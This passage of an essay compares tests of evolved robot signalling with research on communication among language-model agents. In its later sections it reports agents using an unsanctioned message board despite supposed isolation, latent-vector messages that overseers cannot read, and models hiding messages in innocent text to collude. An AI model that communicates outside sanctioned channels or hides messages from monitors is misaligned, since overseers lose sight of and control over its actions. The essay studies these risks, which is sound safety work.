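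### An uninformative signal that mattered more

The mutual information between emission and place is a natural measure of how much these signals reveal about food. For a signal that is either on or off, one way to calculate it starts with the uncertainty about whether the robot is emitting:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of emission. Mutual information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls once the observer knows whether the robot is on food. If robots spend equal time on and off food, the results are:

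| | Referential pair | Beacon pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Emits overall** | 48.8% | 91.2% |
| **Uncertainty, place unknown** | 1.00 bits | 0.43 bits |
| **Uncertainty, place known** | 0.16 bits | 0.34 bits |
| **Mutual information** | 0.84 bits | 0.09 bits |

The robots actually spent nearly 60 per cent of their time on food, but using that figure changes the results only slightly, to about 0.81 bits for the referential signal and 0.08 bits for the beacon. By this measure, the referential signal is roughly ten times as informative. Yet disabling the signal lowered the referential pair's score by only 0.128 points, compared with 0.497 for the beacon pair.

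This is partly because the calculation leaves out direction. A beacon that is always on carries no information about food, but the receiver can still use it to locate the sender. If the sender has stopped at the food, moving towards the sender also brings the receiver to the food. The random version supports this explanation, because signals from random directions lowered the beacon pair's score to 0.203.

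The calculation also treats each time step separately. In the beacon pair, breaks in the signal are rare, but a robot that is silent at a given step is on food about 99 per cent of the time. The robots made 15 decisions a second. If breaks occurred independently, a robot on food would have at least one break in 94 per cent of seconds, compared with 3 per cent for a robot elsewhere. The presence or absence of a break in a given second would then carry about 0.75 bits. The breaks may well come in bunches, which would lower this figure, but an observer who looked only at single steps could still miss most of the information. The breaks also remained in the random version, so they were not enough for the robots to do well without the direction.

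A high information value can also be misleading, because the signal may not help the robots. Montes-Gonzalez also evolved robots with built-in reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles. In one such pair, the robots emitted a signal during 97.1 per cent of their time on food and 16.4 per cent of their time elsewhere. On the same equal-time assumption, the signal carries about 0.57 bits about whether a robot is on food. The pair scored 0.257 normally and 0.268 with the signal disabled. Randomising the signal's direction lowered the score to 0.195, so the robots did respond to the signal, but it brought them no overall benefit.

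### Why removing a signal can exaggerate its value

Montes-Gonzalez warns that the beacon pair's score of 0.103 may not be due to lost information alone. These robots had almost always received a signal, so its absence may have disrupted their behaviour regardless of the information it carried, as a blank message can disrupt a trained agent's. The silent pair scored 0.574 without any signal, so losing the beacon's information need not lower the score by nearly 0.5 points.

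Silence was less likely to disrupt the referential pair, because each robot regularly received no signal when its partner was away from the food. This pair did worse with random directions than with silence, as expected if false directions send robots the wrong way. The beacon pair did worse with silence, which suggests that the missing input itself caused some of the drop in performance. However, another beacon pair, evolved in a larger arena, scored 0.082 with the signal disabled and only 0.029 with random directions, so the comparison is not decisive.

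Researchers who disable parts of language models have the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, with no reason to be neutral for a network. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), substituting an average value or one from another input keeps a network closer to its normal state. These substitutions remove only the information that varies between inputs. For the beacon pair, an experimenter could replay the signals and directions from another episode, much as Shibuya and colleagues replaced a robot with a recording of its movements. The receiver would then get a familiar pattern that was wrong for the current episode.

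### Depending on a signal and gaining from it

Even a clean removal test measures how much the finished robots depend on a signal, which can differ greatly from how much the signal improved their performance. *Emergent communication enhances foraging behaviour in evolved swarms* (Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with simulated colonies of 15 ants that had to carry food from three piles to a nest. Every ant had the same neural network, and could deposit and smell a pheromone that spread through the arena and evaporated. The rules did not specify when to deposit the pheromone or how to respond to it, and depositing it lowered the score by a few points.

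The researchers tested the best evolved colonies in 100 trials, with 150 units of food available in each:

| Colony | Median food collected |
|---|---|
| **Evolved with pheromone** | 137 |
| **Same colony, unable to smell pheromone** | 0 |
| **Evolved without pheromone** | 97 |
| **Hand-written rules, with pheromone** | 117.5 |

The advantage of having pheromone was closer to 40 units than to the 137 that the first two rows might suggest, because a colony that had never had pheromone still collected 97. Ants that evolved with pheromone had come to rely on it for tasks that ants without it managed with their other senses. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues compare one evolutionary run that had pheromone with one that didn't, so some of the 40 units could be due to chance differences between runs.

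The pheromone's meaning is less clear. In generation 200, it was concentrated around the food and the nest. By generation 600, it covered the arena almost evenly, and later it formed trails between the food and the nest. The correlation between seeing food and depositing pheromone rose from 0.14 in generation 10 to 0.31 in generation 1,600. The ants also came to turn towards the side with the stronger smell. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues conclude that the pheromone works as an attractor, but they describe these correlations as only an initial overview because the correlations don't account for the network's internal state.

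### Making the information unnecessary

If robots signal because others need to know where the food is, they should stop when the others can find it themselves. Montes-Gonzalez tested this by giving both robots a compass that showed the direction and proximity of the food. Emission fell below 1.5 per cent by generation 65 and to zero by generation 90. The robots scored 0.928 in all three versions of the test. This supports the view that signalling persists because the information is useful, although Montes-Gonzalez evolved only one pair with a compass.

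In *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, Chrupała (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated colonies of bee-like agents. A dance that pointed towards food evolved readily when food was moderately hard to find. It did not evolve when food was so plentiful that the agents found it without help, or so scarce that they rarely found any to signal.

Chrupała tested whether the dance worked by comparing the success of agents that had followed one with that of agents searching at random at the same time. This test doesn't alter the signal, so it can't disrupt the agents' behaviour. It is reliable here because chance largely determines which agents follow a dance. If robots near the food were more likely to follow signals, followers would find the food more often even if the signals were useless.

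Making the food harder to find had a less simple effect on Montes-Gonzalez's robots. In an arena 1.5 metres wide, two of three new runs evolved a signal that the robots used, the same proportion as in the small arena. But the strategies no longer scored alike:

| Strategy | Evolved in small arena | Loss when moved to large arena | Evolved in large arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Referential** | 0.588 | 5% | 0.551 |
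| **Silent** | 0.574 | 36% | 0.387 |
| **Beacon** | 0.600 | 23% | 0.229 |

The referential signal did best in both tests. Montes-Gonzalez describes the overall order as the same in both, but the beacon pair did better than the silent pair after the move and worse than it when evolved in the large arena. Each main condition had only three runs, all in simulation, which is too few to show whether beacons are generally worse than silence.

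Another way to test a signal's function is to make the information it is thought to carry less useful. In *The improvement of signal communication for a foraging task using evolutionary robotics*, Aldana-Franco, Montes-González and Nolfi (2024) evolved groups of six robots in an arena with food and poison. In 70 per cent of 30 runs, the robots evolved to signal at the food, and in the rest they evolved no signal. In 30 further runs, the researchers stopped a robot's motors as soon as it reached the food. Robots could no longer circle the food while signalling, or move to make room for others, so attracting others was less useful.

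No population in these runs evolved to signal at the food. In half of the runs, robots signalled on the ordinary grey floor, typically when close to an object. In 20 per cent they signalled at the poison, and in 30 per cent they did not signal. The signal therefore marked different things in different runs, depending on what was useful. Aldana-Franco and colleagues interpret the signal on the grey floor as a collision warning. They recorded where robots signalled but not how other robots responded, so it is still a hypothesis that receivers treat the signal as a warning. A staged encounter could test this.

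### The same signal under different physics

The meaning of a signal can also depend on how well receivers can act on it. In *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026), two robots that had evolved in a flat, simplified simulator had to find food in a three-dimensional one with friction, inertia and collisions, using the same network weights. Robot A reached the food from one of 30 starting arrangements, and robot B from none.

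The all-or-nothing measure overstates the failure. A trial counted as a success only if a robot came within 8 centimetres of the food, and the published closeness scores imply that robot A stopped between 8 and 9 centimetres away in seven other trials.

Montes-Gonzalez then tested whether robot B failed because the signal did not show where the sender was. When robot A signalled and robot B was far from the food, robot B's network received the sender's direction. Robot B's closest approach to the food improved in seven trials and worsened slightly in four. It came within 9 centimetres in two trials but never reached the food. Montes-Gonzalez concludes that robot B's navigation was probably at least part of the problem. However, the sender's direction replaced the food's direction in the network's input.

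Montes-Gonzalez develops from these results the hypothesis of "implicit spatial coding", that some of a signal's information lies in the physical setting where it evolved. For example, a signal may have coincided with a particular arrangement of robots and food in the flat simulator that no longer occurred in the other simulator. The study does not establish this, because it covers only one pair of robots and lacks both comparable scores from the original simulator and a record of when the signals occurred.

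In *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) continued the evolution in the three-dimensional simulator for another 150 generations. Robot A now reached the food in 49.8 per cent of trials with signals and 49.0 per cent without them. Robot B reached it in 71.2 per cent with signals and 73.4 per cent without. Chance could explain both differences. Stuck robots, however, got free at 12.2 per cent of decision points with a signal and 1.5 per cent of those without one. Montes-Gonzalez suggests that a signal meant to draw a partner to the food mainly helped stuck robots.

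The comparison does not show that the signal freed the trapped robots, because a robot received a signal only after its partner had reached the food, so moments with and without a signal also differed in time and place. To separate these causes, an experimenter could trap robots in the same position and switch on the signal in a random half of the trials. It is also unclear how far the signal evolved, if at all, since a fixed rule made robots at the food signal 90 per cent of the time and the scoring rewarded them for signalling. These robots, like those in the earlier transfer study, had an input for the direction of the food. Montes-Gonzalez suggests that this input may explain why communication in the earlier study needed additional supporting mechanisms.

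### The order of the tests

Tests on finished robots should come before new evolutionary runs because they are much cheaper. On Montes-Gonzalez's computer, simulating 100 one-minute episodes with three versions of the signal would take about 15 minutes, while evolving one pair took about six hours. A sensible order is:

| Test | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| **1. Record the signal's strength, direction, start, duration and gaps in each situation** | That a feature carries information, if it never varies with the situation |
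| **2. Remove everything that receivers get through the channel** | That the robots depend on the channel, if neither their scores nor their movements change |
| **3. Replace one feature at a time with values from another trial** | That the loss in step 2 came only from an unfamiliar input, if the score still falls |
| **4. Play a signal from one situation in another** | That the signal merely disturbs receivers, if they act as the original situation required |
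| **5. Evolve new populations without the channel** | That robots do equally well without signals, if the new populations score lower |
| **6. Evolve new populations in which the supposed information is unnecessary or useless** | That this information is what sustains the signal, if the signal evolves as before |

Step 4 would make Bernard and colleagues' timing test more specific. If a late signal means a distant site, delaying an early signal should send the receiver to the distant site, rather than just make it miss the food more often.

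Steps 5 and 6 each need many runs, because identical experiments can produce different codes. They also can't replace the earlier steps, since in Montes-Gonzalez's small arena the silent pair scored about as well as the two pairs that relied on signals.

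## What the robot experiments imply for groups of AI agents (2025 and 2026)

Many of the tests developed for robots could also be useful for groups of AI agents. Most of these agents are language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, and they use software tools to run programs, edit files and write to one another. Cazenille and colleagues would count even robots with full command of language as a swarm, as long as they had to coordinate without central control. But language models have already learned human language before they meet another agent, whereas a robot's lamp has no meaning until the robots evolve a use for it.

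### Agents that already share a language

A shared language removes much of the problem of getting signalling started, because agents that read "the food is in the north corner" do not have to evolve a response first. A shared language also breaks the symmetry of Lewis's game, since an agent that swapped the words "food" and "poison" would mislead every other agent that knows English. Identical experiments with language models should therefore begin with the same signalling code, although training could still change it.

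Most groups of agents also lack a common history of selection. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), many rely on elaborate written instructions (prompts) rather than joint training, though this is unlikely to last. Human writing, rather than past effects on other agents, shapes the messages in a prompted group, so they are not signals in Maynard Smith and Harper's sense. The robot findings on how selection shapes a code apply most directly where training rewards agents for what their messages achieve.

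Agents that communicate in language can also fail to coordinate. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) reports that the models of early 2025 generally struggled to coordinate when they could perceive and communicate only locally, as swarm robots do.

### Agents trained for a shared reward

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained language-model agents together. In one task, four copies of a small model each received a private number, and at least one of them had to submit all four numbers in ascending order. The agents chose when to send messages and when to read them. All four received the same reward:

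reward = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of token allowance used)

Here S is 1 if any agent submits the correct list and 0 otherwise. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A team that succeeded with half its allowance therefore received 0.875.

Teams trained in this way solved 93 per cent of new problems. When training rewarded each agent only for its own correct list, teams solved 13 per cent. These agents increasingly waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing.

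This resembles the 2009 robots that stopped lighting up at the food, but those robots could lose their places by lighting up, whereas these agents just gained nothing by sharing. Identical weights also do not encourage cooperation as identical genomes do. Robot clones evolved useful signals even under individual selection, but Jha and colleagues' agents, which were also copies of one model, stopped sharing when rewarded individually. This is probably because reinforcement learning credits particular actions. When one agent succeeded by using another's number, training reinforced what the successful agent had done but not the message that had helped it.

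Jha and colleagues trained each version only once. Their analysis also concerns who sent messages and when, so it does not show whether the agents' words kept their ordinary meanings.

### Whether words keep their ordinary meanings

The best recent evidence on wording comes from text that models write for themselves. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding only a correct answer. The wording then doesn't directly affect the reward, just as the blue light didn't directly affect the robots' score.

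Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, compared this method with training on worked examples, which teaches a model to reproduce given text. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, five times with each method. Three other models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed which answer it would reach. The separately trained copies of each model also read one another's solutions.

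In the table, a negative difference means that readers followed the reward-trained models less well than the models trained on examples:

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after reward training | Difference for outside readers | Difference for separately trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| **Gemma** | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| **Qwen** | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

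The writing became harder to follow in the two models that had to learn most of the task. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. But the test does not measure wording alone, because a solution is also harder to guess from its first half when its key figure comes later.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that each reward-trained copy drifted in its own direction, much as separate robot runs ended in different codes. Their results do not fully establish this, because text that is harder for everyone to read will also be harder for the other copies. Comparing how well each copy read its own text with how well it read the others' would separate the two explanations.

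They also prove that rewarding only the answer sets no upper limit on drift, and that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift covers answers as well as wording. Suppose that people get a problem right 90 per cent of the time, and that a model writes exactly as they do but is right with probability q. The drift is then

0.9 ln(0.9/q) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − q))

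This is 0.37 if q is 99.9 per cent and 1.06 if q is 99.9999 per cent, and it grows without limit as the errors disappear. The second proof therefore does not show that better models must write less readably. Sullivan and Koller reply that if human-like but faulty reasoning reliably led to correct answers, the words would no longer have their original meaning.

Messages between agents differ from this private text because another agent has to understand them. That should slow drift when an agent has many partners, but copies trained together can change how they send and read messages at the same time, as Marocco and Nolfi's robots did. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2020 experiment by Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman in which word meanings shifted as older, smaller language models learned to play communication games together. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*,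 argue that interacting models may also come to share distinctions that their readable messages only partly reveal. This is a hypothesis about future groups, not an experimental result.

Models can also depart from ordinary words without further training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had a model describe one of ten pictures so that a partner could pick it out. When GPT-4o could use only one word, it invented between 14 and 64 per cent of its words, depending on the set of pictures. Some, such as "Surfdog", were easy to guess, but others, such as "Zylo", were not. When it could use two words, it invented almost none. Pressure to be brief can therefore make messages less readable, and Jha and colleagues' penalty for tokens applies a mild form of this pressure.

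### Messages without words

A language model calculates with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and converts the results into words. Some systems skip the words and pass the vectors from one model to another. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) reports that compressing these messages to the length of eight tokens made communication up to 24 times faster.

These messages can be much larger than a robot's. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), each message consists of 512 16-bit numbers, or 8,192 bits, while a Gianduja robot sends one bit. Each agent receives only the average of the other agents' messages, so an observer who decoded one sender's message would still not know what the receiver got.

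According to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026), exchanging vectors makes sense when agents are closely connected, ordinary language is too inefficient, and people can interpret the channel well enough to find faults. The last condition is hard to meet because the exchange leaves no readable transcript. But exchanging vectors usually requires access to the internal workings of both models, and researchers with that access can alter the messages.

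Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, did this with several released systems. In one test, a sender read a list that matched four invented names with four code words. The receiver saw only one code word and had to pick the matching name. Cheng and colleagues then replaced the sender's vectors. For one of the five models they tested, with 1,500 trials per row, the results were:

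| Vectors that reached the receiver | Correct |
|---|---|
| **From the matching list** | 100% |
| **From a list that could not answer the question** | 24.3% |
| **From another problem** | 11.1% |
| **All zeros** | 1.8% |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With vectors from another problem, the receiver did worse than that because it gave the answer that fitted the other problem about 64 per cent of the time. The message therefore steered the receiver towards a particular answer rather than just disrupting it. With zeros, the receiver did far worse than guessing, so the zeros must also have disrupted it.

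The result was different on standard tests, which the receiver could often solve alone. For a set of medical questions, replacing the vectors with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 percentage points, but replacing them with vectors from another question lowered it by only 0.4, which could be due to chance. The receiver needed some normal input but made little or no use of the information it contained about the question. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the information in a message from the information the receiver uses.

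### Coordination through shared storage

Like Bernard and colleagues' robots, language-model agents can pass information in ways that nobody planned. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, studied a much simpler case under controlled conditions. Four agents each received an arithmetic problem and a place to store notes. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but all four shared it. Two of the problems depended on each other. In one trial, the first agent had to add the digits of 861298 (34) and the second those of 659838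 (39). Both then had to report the product, 1,326, although neither was given the other's number.

With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at least one agent read another's note in all 50 trials, and both linked agents answered correctly in 48. To find out what made this possible, the researchers changed one feature at a time in two independently built versions of the experiment. When each agent had a private store, joint success fell to zero in both versions, from 49 of 50 trials in one and 47 of 50 in the other. Without the instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, agents read one another's notes in only one trial of 50 in each version.

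Models differed mainly in whether they wrote down intermediate results. Two Gemini models never read another agent's note in the main experiment. But in 493 of the 501 trials where a note from another agent was visible, at least one agent read such a note.

In the terms used for robots, these notes may have been cues. An agent could store a result for its own use, and another agent could benefit from finding it. Abrahamsson and colleagues did not measure whether agents wrote any notes for others. Counting how often agents read notes also overstates communication. In one trial, two agents with unrelated problems happened to choose the same label, and the second note replaced the first. The first agent then read 77 from the second note, noted that it was wrong and submitted its own answer, 52.

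Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested what leads agents to communicate. Five copies of the same model had to predict the outputs of hidden mathematical functions, and all had access to a shared folder that their instructions did not mention. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. When it held a note from a fictitious agent asking to share data, agents based on four of the five models tested wrote messages there. Of the 150 agents based on GPT-6 Luna, 149 saw the note and none replied.

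*The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs unintended coordination between agents on a public wiki and gives a rival explanation for such cases, which is that copies of one model may act alike without influencing one another. Mi and colleagues' simulated prey may have done this. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, the private store rules out this explanation for joint success.

Of the three parallels with robots, this one has the strongest experimental support. However, the agents discovered a channel rather than evolving a code, since they used ordinary words, labels and numbers.

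### What assessments of multi-agent risk cover

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation sorts the ways AI systems can fail together into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven risk factors. Emergent communication is relevant to collusion and to at least three of the risk factors (information asymmetries, selection pressures and emergent agency), though it is not a separate category. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite related work on whether models can collude by hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The models of 2024 could do this only to a limited extent, but more capable models did better.

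The foundation's later analysis, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes that the message board made the agents more capable, because they used what others had shared. Readable messages can therefore create risks without any private code. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that communication between agents could eventually exceed communication that involves people, but stresses that its effects at that scale are still uncertain.

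### How much readable text helps

Text gives an observer a much better starting point than a robot's lamp does. An observer can compare a note that reads "C_B = 34" with the agent's problem and check it by adding six digits. Readable messages also show how a group organises its work. Eichhorn and colleagues gave some agents an official message board and sorted their posts by purpose, such as reporting a result or proposing a plan. Agents based on Gemini 4 Argon often planned together before they used up their observations, and their average score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it.

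But fluent text can make an observer too confident. A reward-trained model in Sullivan and Koller's experiment used ordinary words to refer to something else, writing about the cost of a dog when the problem concerned the cost of grooming it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that text can be coherent from one sentence to the next and still skip steps that only a stronger model could fill in.

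A clear message may also have no effect. On Eichhorn and colleagues' board, agents based on Claude Fable 5.1 often posted a summary after finishing their work. When all their tasks were the same and they could make 16 or 32 observations per function, no other agent read these posts. Someone who read only the transcript might have mistaken the summaries for cooperation, much as Lowe and colleagues' unused messages looked informative.

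The amount of text is another difficulty. *How good are slop-vestigators* tested whether language models could investigate a large collection of agent messages. The best models recovered at most 51 per cent of the findings they were scored on.

Readable text therefore makes it easier to guess what a message means, but not to show what it does.

### Which robot tests researchers have used

Altering messages is the cheapest test for AI agents, as it is for robots. Abrahamsson and colleagues ran two versions of the follow-up experiment, one of which cost $43.60 for 16 sets of 50 trials, or about five cents per four-agent trial. Such tests are still uncommon in training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found few methods that estimate how much a single message contributed to a team's result.

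The test is also harder to interpret with language models than with robots. Floreano and colleagues' robots had no way to judge whether a light was misleading, but a language model may recognise an altered message as wrong, as the agent that rejected 77 did. If a false message has no effect, the agent may be ignoring all messages or only that one.

Replacing the partner shows whether a code works outside the pair that uses it. Carmeli and colleagues asked models to invent descriptions that an outside observer would not understand. Even when the partners did not share their codes, two copies of GPT-4o identified the right picture in up to 71 per cent of games, about 30 percentage points more than the best pairs of different models. Eichhorn and colleagues built each group from copies of one model, so their results may not hold for mixed groups.

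A stricter test is to train a new receiver on the messages. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) trained one small network to describe a hidden rule to another in eight invented symbols. A new receiver that learned from the finished messages solved 11 to 12 per cent of problems with new rules, compared with 15.8 per cent for the original receiver. When the messages were shuffled between problems, a new receiver solved 0.4 per cent, so the unshuffled messages carried information that a new receiver could learn to use.

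Repeating the training is the test that takes the most computation. Sullivan and Koller needed 30 training runs, which was feasible because their models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights. In Jha and colleagues' number task, a single run involved 51,200 attempts by teams of four. Outside researchers cannot repeat the training of a large commercial model, so they cannot check whether another run would have produced different habits of communication.

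Capone repeated the training on a small scale with pairs of language models that played the same game with invented symbols. The code collapsed in all eight runs, four under each of two training schedules, and the sender gave much the same message whatever the rule. When Capone also rewarded messages for depending on what the sender saw, seven of eight saved versions had an informative code. Knowing a human language did not help these models establish a new code, and they needed the extra reward.
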